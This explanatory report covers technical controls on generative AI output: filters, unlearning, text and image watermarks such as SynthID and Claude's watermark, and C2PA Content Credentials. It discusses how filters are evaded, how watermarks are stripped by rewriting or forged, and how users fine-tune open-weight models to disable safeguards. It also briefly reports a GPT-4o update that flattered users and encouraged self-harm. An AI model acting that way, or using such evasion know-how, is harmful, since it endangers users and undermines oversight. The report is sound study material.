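# Provenance tracking, output filters, model editing and unlearning as controls on what generative AI produces

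## How a generative model produces an output and where it can be controlled

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called the prompt. It relies on a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned from examples during training. A model trained on billions of web pages or pictures can reproduce much that its developer does not want it to, such as private data, copyrighted characters or instructions for making weapons. Its output can also pass for human work. Once a model exists, developers have four main ways of dealing with these problems. Provenance tracking marks an output or traces where it came from. An output filter checks what the model has produced and can withhold it. Model editing changes the model's response to chosen inputs. Unlearning aims to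 make chosen material impossible to obtain from the model. How well each method works, and who can undo it, depends largely on the stage of production at which it is applied.

### From prompt to output

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies them by its weights and mixes in information from the other tokens. The intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for every prompt, while the weights stay the same between requests.

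After the last layer, every token in the model's vocabulary has a score for how well it would continue the text. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, write the result as p(x_t | x_<t), the probability of each candidate for position t given all the tokens before it. The system then samples the next token, picking it at random according to these probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

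In an invented example, a model has only three candidates to follow "The cat sat on the": "mat" with a score of 3, "sofa" with 2 and "moon" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent, so roughly one run in four continues with "sofa". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "mat" to 88 percent. Raising it to 2 reduces "mat" to 55 percent and increases "moon" to 12 percent.

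Sampling is why one prompt can yield different answers. It also makes it hard to guarantee what a model will output, since an unlikely continuation is still possible. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) therefore suggest that success may depend on how often undesirable text appears rather than whether it ever does.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise. At each of a series of steps, the model estimates which part of the picture is noise and subtracts some of it. The prompt influences each estimate so that the final picture fits the words.

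### One request through a hosted system

People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A filter is one of these additional parts, so a system can have a control that the model itself lacks.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how a hosted system, which runs on the developer's computers and which users reach over the internet, handles a request for a picture. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies, and the system can refuse it before the image generator receives anything. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the text and any pictures the user has uploaded. This safety model also checks the generated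 picture before the user sees it. For provenance, the picture carries C2PA metadata, which records how the file was made, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

In general terms, a request offers six places to intervene.

| Point of control | What someone can do there | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Refuse the request, or add instructions to it | During the request |
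| Weights | Edit a response or unlearn material by changing the numbers | Before the request |
| Internal activations | Redirect the computation, for instance with an added module | During the request |
| Token choice | Watermark the text, or lower the scores of unwanted tokens | During the request |
| Finished output | Block it, mark it, or compare it with the training text | Usually before delivery |
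| File after delivery | Look for a watermark or a signed record | Afterwards |

Intervening in token choice leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the cat example, subtracting 5 from the score of "mat" cuts its probability from 70.5 percent to under 2 percent and raises the probability of "sofa" to 87 percent.

Watermarks and filters run while a model is answering a request. SynthID-Text, the text watermark that Dathathri and colleagues describe, modifies only the sampling step and leaves training unchanged. Most editing and unlearning happens before the request, when a developer changes the weights, and every later request goes to the changed model.

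Some unlearning methods act while the model is answering instead of changing its original weights. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, lists methods that add examples or confidentiality instructions to the prompt, methods that attach a module to alter the activations, and methods that use an assistant model to offset the final scores. A change to the weights stays with the model when it is copied or moved, but these controls work only while someone runs them.

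### What each control changes

Provenance tracking gives readers information about an output but does not block it. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content that a matching detector can find. A Content Credential is a cryptographically signed record attached to the file under the C2PA standard. Tracing searches the training text for passages that match an output. What happens next depends on the reader, the platform or, in the case of the European Union's marking duty, the law.

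An output filter determines whether the user receives what the model has produced. Often the filter is a classifier, a model that gives a text or image a score for belonging to a category such as "harmful", and the system blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. The generator can still produce the material that the filter blocks.

Model editing changes the answers a model gives to particular inputs. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive after a model's training has ended. The edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change, includes "Who runs the company?" and its paraphrases, but not "Who founded the company?". A good edit changes every answer inside the scope and none outside it. Some methods train a second network, called an editor network, to compute the required change to the model's weights.

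Unlearning starts from a forget set, the examples that the model should unlearn, and usually a retain set on which it should stay the same. Ren and colleagues define the goal by comparison. Let p* be the output probabilities of an ideal model, retrained without the forget set, and let D measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. Unlearning then looks for the probabilities p_u that come closest to the ideal:

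p_u = argmin_p D(p, p*)

Under this definition, the unlearned model should provide as little information about the forget set as possible and still answer well on everything else.

### Removal and suppression

The word "unlearning" refers to two aims, and in practice a method can achieve one without the other. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights. Suppression keeps chosen content out of the outputs, whether or not the weights still encode it.

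*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman to illustrate the gap between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs. Suppose a developer deletes every picture of him from the training data and trains a new model from scratch. Removal is complete, because the new model was never trained on the character, but nothing suppresses outputs that resemble him. The training data still includes spiders, masks, comic-book heroes and tight red and blue suits, so a user who describes that combination in a prompt may get something very close to Spiderman.

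Conversely, a developer who leaves the model unchanged and blocks every picture that resembles Spiderman suppresses those outputs, to the extent that the filter is accurate, but removes nothing from the model. The filter also has to recognise Spiderman, which it probably learned to do from its own training data, so the system would still contain knowledge of the character even if the generator had none.

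CommonCanvas, a real image generator, comes close to the first case. Its training images all have Creative Commons licences and include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. But Bogen and colleagues point out that the data did contain people's own photographs of the character, taken at places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas is therefore better evidence that it is hard to decide what to delete than that a model can draw something absent from its training data.

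Both examples show a problem with defining unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. If the ideal model p* can draw Spiderman, an unlearned model that matches p* perfectly can draw him too. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) therefore treats equivalence with retraining as insufficient for generative models, and considers whether the unwanted content stays absent under varied and reworded prompts.

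Passing such a test would establish only suppression, not removal. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image and other generators, warns that a model can stop producing certain data while its weights still encode them, where an attack may recover them. Ren and colleagues review findings that many techniques intended to remove data may in effect only suppress them. Whether a deletion law or a copyright claim requires removal or only suppression is a separate question.

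### How to measure a control

Filters and detectors can flag acceptable items by mistake (false positives) or fail to flag items that they should (missed cases). Either error rate alone can mislead. OpenAI tested the safeguards of Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to provoke forbidden pictures. With one of the two models in the release, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user.

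That last number is small partly because most of the prompts produced nothing forbidden. As a share of only the prompts that the safeguards either blocked or missed, it is about one in 21. The same calculation gives well under one in 100 for sexual content and more than one in five for pictures that assist wrongdoing. These ratios are rough because, according to OpenAI, its automatic labels contain errors and some categories have few examples. The test set also contained no ordinary requests, so it cannot measure how often the safeguards block harmless ones.

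An earlier test, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), measured both missed violations and wrongful refusals. With filters on prompts and outputs, 4.5 percent of a set of adversarial conversations ended in a violation, and the system wrongly refused 5.9 percent of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model cut violations to 2.9 percent but more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4 percent.

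When a filter handles many requests, even a low rate of wrongly flagged requests matters. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 acceptable ones.

Editing and unlearning risk damaging unrelated abilities. A developer could stop a model from drawing Spiderman by deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the model would also lose the ability to draw many other things. Suppression carries a similar risk. Ji and colleagues mention that a model kept from producing violent content may become unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. Damage can also build up. *ContinualFlow* (2025) cites work in which repeated removals reduced output quality even for unrelated prompts.

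The controls also differ in cost. Retraining from scratch is the surest form of removal, but it is often too expensive for today's largest models, so researchers look for cheaper approximations. A filter costs much less to set up but adds computation to every request it checks.

### Who can switch a control off

In a hosted system, only the developer can remove a filter or alter the weights, though users can look for prompts that evade the filter. Once users receive the output file, they can crop, convert or rewrite it.

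An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that a developer can release filters alongside the weights, but users can easily disable the filters. Users can also disable a watermark that depends on the sampling code, because whoever runs the model chooses how to sample from it.

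The main attraction of editing and unlearning for open-weight models is that changes to the weights are included in the download. These changes are not permanent, because users can train the weights further, and people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that, given enough data and further training, users can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make the work burdensome.

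A developer can replace a faulty model on a hosted service, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because existing copies would remain in use.

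## Watermarks in generated text: SynthID-Text and Claude

A text watermark changes only the random draw that picks each token, so it interferes with a model's answer less than any other control applied during a request. The draw depends on a secret key, which a detector later uses to recognise the text.

Other ways of recognising machine-written text have serious drawbacks. A company could compare suspect texts with an archive of its model's responses, but it would have to store all its users' conversations. Classifiers trained to spot the typical features of machine prose need no archive, but their accuracy varies, and Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. Information Age reports that OpenAI shelved its own classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy.

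### How SynthID-Text picks a token

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the method in May of that year, and the paper by Dathathri and colleagues followed in *Nature* in October. At each position in the text, the software goes through four steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens in a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. This number is the seed.
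2. From the seed it computes a g-value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with a new set of g-values for each round of a tournament. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same g-values, but to anyone without the key they look like coin flips.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times, and sorts them into pairs. In each pair the candidate with the higher g-value wins, and chance settles ties.
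4. The winners meet in the next round, under that round's g-values, until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running the full tournament would require 2^30 candidates, more than a billion, for every token, so they compute the winning probabilities directly with an equivalent calculation. On Gemma 7B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, the watermark raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57 percent.

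The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recomputes the g-values of the tokens in the text and, in its simplest version, averages them:

Score(x) = (1 / mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and r_t is the seed at position t. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average more because tokens with high g-values tend to win their rounds.

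### One round with two candidates

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains Claude's watermark with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose a model gives each word a probability of 50 percent and the tournament has a single round. The software draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and that word wins whatever its g-value. When it draws two different words, it picks the winner by comparing their g-values.

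| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Average g-value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Average of the four cases | | 50% | 0.625 |

On average "overcast" still wins half the time, so the watermark has not changed the model's word probabilities. But the winner's g-value averages 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the detector measures this surplus. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the probabilities stay the same on average whenever each match has exactly two candidates, for any number of rounds. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) relies on this theorem.

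The surplus depends on how predictable the next token is. Two independent draws produce the same token with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. In that case the winner's g-value averages 1/2. If the draws differ, the winner has the higher of two random g-values, which averages 3/4 because both are 0 only a quarter of the time. The expected g-value of the chosen token is therefore

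E[g] = ½ Σp² + ¾ (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

For two equally likely words, this gives the 0.625 in the table. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, Σp² is 0.9802 and the expected g-value is only about 0.505.

For a 200-token passage without a watermark, the average g-value has a standard deviation of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. A watermarked passage of the same length would average about 3.5 standard deviations above chance if every choice were an even one between two tokens, but only 0.14 if every choice were 99-to-1. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector would catch roughly 89 percent of the first kind of passage and 1.4 percent of the second. Text made up of 99-to-1 choices would need about 128,000 tokens to produce as strong a signal as 200 tokens of even choices.

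Short watermarked texts are hard to detect even when the wording is unconstrained. At 50 tokens, the even choices average only 1.8 standard deviations above chance, and the same detector would miss about 70 percent of such passages.

Factual and exact text is hard to watermark because the model has few suitable tokens to choose from. Anthropic points out that "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" has one correct continuation, as does "2 + 2 =". The tournament cannot favour an alternative if nearly every candidate is the same token. Code also allows few free choices, except in comments and arbitrary names. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so they may be harder to watermark.

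Using 30 rounds gives more evidence from each token, but with diminishing returns. In the example, the first round often raises one word's probability to 75 percent. This leaves less uncertainty for the second round to use, so the expected g-value falls from 0.625 in the first round to 0.609 in the second. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects all existing layered watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities on average. It proposes making each layer weaker, which improved detection in its experiments.

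### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published an earlier watermark in 2023. It uses a key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount before sampling. The detector counts the green tokens in a text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, describes this change to the scores as a single shift of the whole distribution.

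Raising the scores of green tokens shifts word probabilities even on average, unlike a two-candidate tournament. Suppose one word has a probability of 90 percent and its only rival 10 percent, each is green half the time, and green adds 2 to a token's score. The likelier word then has a 98.5 percent chance if it alone is green, 55 percent if only its rival is, and 90 percent if both have the same colour, which happens half the time. The average is 83 percent, so the likelier word would appear less often than it would without the watermark. In a one-round tournament, the corresponding chances are 99, 81 and 90 percent, which average exactly 90.

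SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting with more than two candidates in each match, which does distort the probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues compared this setting with the green-list method on 200-token texts and found that it had substantially higher detection rates for the same effect on text quality.

### Quality and variety

Google tested the two-candidate version on live users of its chatbot Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the ratings of nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

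These rates are shares of the feedback that users chose to leave, so the trial could miss faults that users overlooked. In a smaller study, raters directly compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers by Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation of several sentences. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

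Anthropic cites both studies to support its claim that the watermark has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's answers. It says its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. Many users were unconvinced. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the most prominent objection was that a watermark would unavoidably degrade code. Information Age reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions, for reasons that included worries about legal contracts and medical records.

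There is little mathematical support for the fear that watermarking will lead to more errors in code. If a model has a 1 percent chance of choosing a wrong token, one round of the tournament raises that chance to about 2 percent for some seeds and cuts it almost to zero for others, but the average stays at 1 percent. The watermark could therefore cause or prevent an error in an individual program, but it should not make errors more frequent overall.

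The evidence that watermarking slightly reduces variety is stronger. The guarantee about probabilities holds on average over random seeds, but a provider uses the same key for many responses. If two people enter the same prompt and their answers begin with the same words, the software favours the same next token for both. In the "overcast" example, one round raises the chance that both answers use the same word from 50 to 56 percent. Dathathri and colleagues say that their deployed version somewhat reduces variety between responses.

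Within a single response, SynthID-Text prevents repetition by switching the watermark off wherever the same four-token context has already occurred. Extending this rule across many responses would preserve more variety but weaken detection and require more computation.

### Claude's watermark since August 2026

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. At first it promised the watermark for Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, with older models to follow. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

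The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In August Anthropic explained that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

Text from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not carry a reliable watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p from its default. Developers who build on these models therefore have some control over whether the text is marked. Top_k restricts sampling to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top_p to the likeliest tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. SynthID-Text itself can work with any such setting that leaves some randomness, so the exception for these models probably comes from the way Anthropic runs them.

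Anthropic offers its watermark detector only in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that need to check their own Claude output can also use it.

A positive result indicates that Claude probably processed the text. It does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it cannot identify the user or the conversation. A negative result is even less informative, because the passage may be too short or too heavily edited, or may come from a model without the watermark. It may also come from another company's model, since Anthropic's detector can find only patterns made with Anthropic's key.

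### What other companies mark

Google has used SynthID-Text in the Gemini chatbot since 2024, but may not use it everywhere its models are available. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's programming interface (API) and found no sign of the watermark. This agreed with Google's account at the time, which mentioned only the Gemini website and app.

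OpenAI waited longer to watermark its text. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that the company decided against watermarking ChatGPT in 2024, after almost 30 percent of surveyed users said they would use it less if it did. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain. By late November, it was marking ChatGPT's text only in the EU. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on, but it is off by default.

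With textGrain, the secret key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the model's own. The system then makes a fresh random draw from the selected set. OpenAI chose this design to better control the balance between detection and variety. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the design leaves a weaker signal for the detector because it limits the key's influence on each choice to a set fraction of the available randomness.

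OpenAI's published detection rates, all measured at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, show how length and predictability affect detection in a working system. On subjects such as psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics.

Results also varied by language, from 69.0 percent in Spanish to 42.2 percent in Romanian, in a test with 500 prompts translated into all official EU languages. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages where detection is weak. SynthID-Text, by contrast, performed consistently across languages in tests by Dathathri and colleagues.

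Meta and Microsoft have also signed the EU code, and the transition period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026). More watermarks will not necessarily make checking easier. T. J. Thomson, a media researcher at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that a major problem is that detectors are incompatible, because each company's software recognises only its own marks. A teacher would need access to every provider's detector to check an essay thoroughly.

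### When the writing is human

A watermark can lead to false attribution even if the detector works perfectly. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a statement itself and uses Claude only to tidy or translate it. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note to lawyers from the law firm Holland & Hart, says that a brief Claude only proofread may carry the same type of signature as one drafted entirely by Claude.

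The chance of detecting the watermark depends on how many words Claude chooses. If Claude proofreads a text of 400 tokens, choosing 20 freely and copying the rest, the copied tokens carry almost no signal because the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. By the one-round calculation, the text's score would average only a quarter of a standard deviation above chance, far too little to detect.

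If Claude translated the same text and faced an even choice at every token, the average would be five standard deviations above chance. Real translation gives Claude less choice, but Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The law firm's warning is therefore sound for translation and heavy editing, but overstated for a light proofread.

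Detection could be unfair to people who write in one language and publish in another. Classifiers may flag them because of their style, and a watermark may flag them because they used an AI translator. A university that treats a positive result as proof of cheating would punish a student who used AI to translate her own essay along with one who had Claude write it.

Detectors also produce ordinary false positives, and as with output filters, even a low rate adds up over many checks. *TextSeal* stresses that such an error can amount to a wrongful accusation. It therefore uses a statistical test that measures how far a score lies above chance, instead of the more sensitive detector that Dathathri and colleagues trained on sample texts.

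### Rewriting and forgery

The watermark survives copying and pasting because it consists of the words themselves, but editing weakens it. In SynthID-Text, each g-value depends on the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token can change the g-values the detector computes for five tokens.

OpenAI measured how replacing words with synonyms affects detection of textGrain in 400-token English passages. Detection fell from about 92 percent to 66 percent when a tenth of the words were replaced, and to 17 percent when a quarter were. A thorough rewrite removes the signal. Anthropic responds that it is then arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but not if another model did.

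Someone might also add a watermark, for instance to discredit a genuine document by making it look machine-written. Dathathri and colleagues list such forgery among the known weaknesses of generative watermarks. SynthID-Text uses the same secret key to add and detect the watermark, so anyone who obtained the key could produce text that passes the test. This gives providers a reason to run detection on their own servers, but outsiders then have to trust the result.

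Researchers are trying to remove this conflict with unforgeable watermarks, which use a pair of keys, as in a digital signature. The provider marks text with a private key, and anyone can check for the mark with a public key that can't be used to make marks. The detector could then be open to everybody, and a valid mark would be strong evidence that the marked words came from the provider's system.

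A signature is typically several hundred bits long, and the model has to encode all of it in its choice of words. This takes a longer passage, with more freedom of wording, than is needed to detect a surplus of high g-values. Unforgeability also conflicts with resistance to editing. A mark that survives small changes will survive the insertion of "not", and the provider would then appear to vouch for a sentence with the opposite meaning. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* addresses this conflict by combining watermarks, so that a detector can check for tampering as well as origin.

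## Signed metadata and watermarks in generated images: Content Credentials and SynthID

Text copied from a chat window has no file attached, so a watermark in the wording is usually the only mark it keeps. Images are normally shared as files, which can hold a signed record alongside the pixels, and the pixels can also hold a watermark.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded high street, downloads it and posts it on a social network with the caption "Our town this morning". The downloaded file has both a Content Credential and a SynthID watermark. Readers of the post can find either one only if it survives any changes that the network, or anyone who passes the picture on, makes to the file.

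### Building a Content Credential

The standard for Content Credentials comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under the rules in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the provider's software builds a credential for a generated picture in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One gives the type of source, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* prescribes the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for pictures from a generative model. Others can record the prompt, link to a credential for the model, or state whether anyone may train on the picture.
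2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if even one pixel changes, and adds this as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate ties the matching public key to a named organisation.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.

Cameras can do the same for photographs. In C2PA's example, a photograph's manifest includes camera details and a thumbnail of the image.

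A viewer's software checks the signature and certificate, then the assertions. It also recomputes the hash. If someone painted a boat into the flooded street but kept the manifest, the new hash would differ from the stored one. If someone changed the source type to pass the picture off as a photograph, the signature would no longer match the claim.

A valid credential therefore shows that a particular organisation made these statements about exactly this file, but not that the statements are true. If a company labelled a generated picture as a photograph and signed it, the signature would still be valid, so viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer.

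The method's main weakness is that the manifest is easily lost. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) list re-encoding, screen capture, format conversion and uploads to services that strip unfamiliar fields as ways this can happen. If the social network compresses the image of the flooded street to save space, it may drop the manifest or keep one whose hash no longer matches. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the manifest.

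Tampering with a credential is easy to notice, but a picture that has lost its credential looks just like one that never had one.

### Training an encoder and a decoder together

A watermark in the pixels can survive changes that destroy the metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermarking system that Google announced in August 2023 and had used on more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper.

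SynthID-Image adds its watermark after a picture is generated, whereas SynthID-Text alters the generation process. A separate network called the encoder slightly changes the picture's pixels, and another network, the decoder, can later score any picture for the presence of the watermark. Google can use the same watermark for all its image models, including future ones, because the encoder needs only the finished picture. Some watermarks added during generation avoid any loss of quality, but they depend on the generator's design, so each new model could require another detector.

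The encoder and decoder learn together, by repeating four steps over many images:

1. The encoder f adds a mark to an image x, which gives f(x).
2. Software applies a random change τ, such as a crop or JPEG compression, to the marked and unmarked versions.
3. The decoder g judges whether each version contains the mark.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping the marked image close to the original.

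Gowal and colleagues express the goal as

min over f, g of E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The function ℓ penalises wrong answers, with +1 standing for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". E is the average over images and random changes, d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The first term penalises missed marks, and the second penalises false positives. Because the random changes happen between the encoder and the decoder, the encoder learns to hide the signal where it will survive them.

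After training, the developers use test images to choose the score above which the decoder reports a watermark, so that false positives stay below a target rate.

### Quality, robustness, capacity and security

A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect, but also easier to see. Bistroń and Piotrowski explain that this conflict is hard to avoid because JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, which is also where an invisible signal is easiest to hide. Cropping, by contrast, can leave the remaining signal at full strength but shift its position, so the decoder can no longer locate it.

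Besides a yes-or-no signal, SynthID-Image can hide a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or company behind the picture. A larger payload leaves less of the image to carry each bit. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. A typical digital signature is longer than that, so the payload can point to a signed record but not contain one.

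Logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white images were difficult to watermark invisibly because they have little room for a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. A picture can therefore lack a watermark even if it comes from a system that normally adds one.

Training the decoder to withstand deliberate attacks may also reduce image quality. The developers can improve the decoder at any time, but new versions must keep recognising old marks because the developers cannot change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

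Marking and detection also need to be fast. Google aims for marking to add less than 10 percent to the time it takes to generate a picture. It expects detection to run orders of magnitude more often, because social networks and search engines may eventually check most of what people share.

### What Google DeepMind measured

To test visibility, Gowal and colleagues generated 1,000 images in 25 categories and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method, half for marked images and half for unmarked ones. Raters saw one image at a time and looked for visible faults. SynthID-O produced the smallest increase in reported faults of the methods tested. With only 5,000 ratings in each group, however, the study could easily miss an increase of about one percentage point.

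Two rival watermarks scored well on automatic measures of image quality, yet the raters noticed the faults they caused.

The robustness test used 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday changes, including rotation, cropping, compression, noise, colour filters and added text. For each method, the researchers set the detector to flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images by mistake, averaged over the strongest version of every change. The table shows the share of marked images that the detector then found. WAM comes from Meta and TrustMark-Q from Adobe.

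| Change to the image | SynthID-O | WAM | TrustMark-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 changes, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 79% |
| All 30 changes, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 69% |
| Spatial changes such as crops and rotations, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 26% |
| Several changes combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 21% |

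The developer ran these tests itself, using the partner version on ordinary photographs instead of generated pictures. The results are strong evidence that a watermark can survive routine editing, but they don't show whether it can survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

Reading the payload was harder than detecting the mark. After the strongest combinations of changes to the image, the decoder recovered 89.46 percent of the bits before error correction. A platform may therefore detect a SynthID mark in a picture without learning exactly which system made it.

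As with output filters, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent can matter when few pictures carry the mark. About half of the detector's positive results would be wrong if one picture in a thousand on a network were marked, compared with fewer than 1 percent if one in ten were. Gowal and colleagues therefore aim for very low false-positive rates and suggest letting the system abstain when the score is unclear.

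### From a copy back to its lost credential

If the image of the flooded street has lost its manifest, its content may still lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it survives changes to the file that would stop the hash from matching. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compares two kinds of soft binding.

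A watermark can contain a key, which software reads from the pixels and looks up in a repository of manifests. A fingerprint is a compact description computed from the picture. Software compares it with a registry of earlier fingerprints. Fingerprinting does not change the picture, so it also works for existing archives, but somebody must have registered the original.

Both methods depend on an organisation keeping the repository online. The recovered manifest describes the original file, so its hash will not match the compressed copy on the social network. The checker has to compare the two pictures, perhaps using a thumbnail in the manifest, before concluding that the manifest belongs to the post.

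Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available watermarks on 85 images with 14 routine changes: JPEG and WebP compression, downscaling, cropping, blur and brightness changes. The watermarks that met the researchers' basic requirements survived everything except cropping. When a crop left only the central quarter of the picture (half the width and half the height), TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal recovered about 50 percent of their bits, no better than guessing. Meta's PixelSeal recovered 82.6 percent and WAM 96.4 percent.

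Even when most of a watermark's bits survive, there may be too many errors to recover a credential. After ordinary JPEG compression, PixelSeal at a low strength kept 98.8 percent of its bits, but all 256 were correct in only 31.8 percent of the images. A checker who already knows which key to expect can tolerate a few errors, but with an unknown picture the checker must either recover the exact key or search for the closest one on record. TrustMark uses some of its bits for error correction and recovered the exact key from every image in the same test.

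Error correction can turn random bits into a valid-looking key. When each unmarked image was checked in four forms, TrustMark's detectors reported a mark in at least one form for 5.9 to 15.3 percent of the images, depending on the version. Looking the key up in the registry should eliminate nearly all of these errors. TrustMark's keys have 61 bits, so if false keys were spread evenly, the chance that one would match any of ten million registered keys would be about 4 in a trillion.

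The risk of a false fingerprint match grows with the registry, because each additional picture is another chance of error. If each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, a search among ten million pictures will produce one on average. Near-identical pictures, such as the same design on two phone cases, caused many of the errors in the benchmark.

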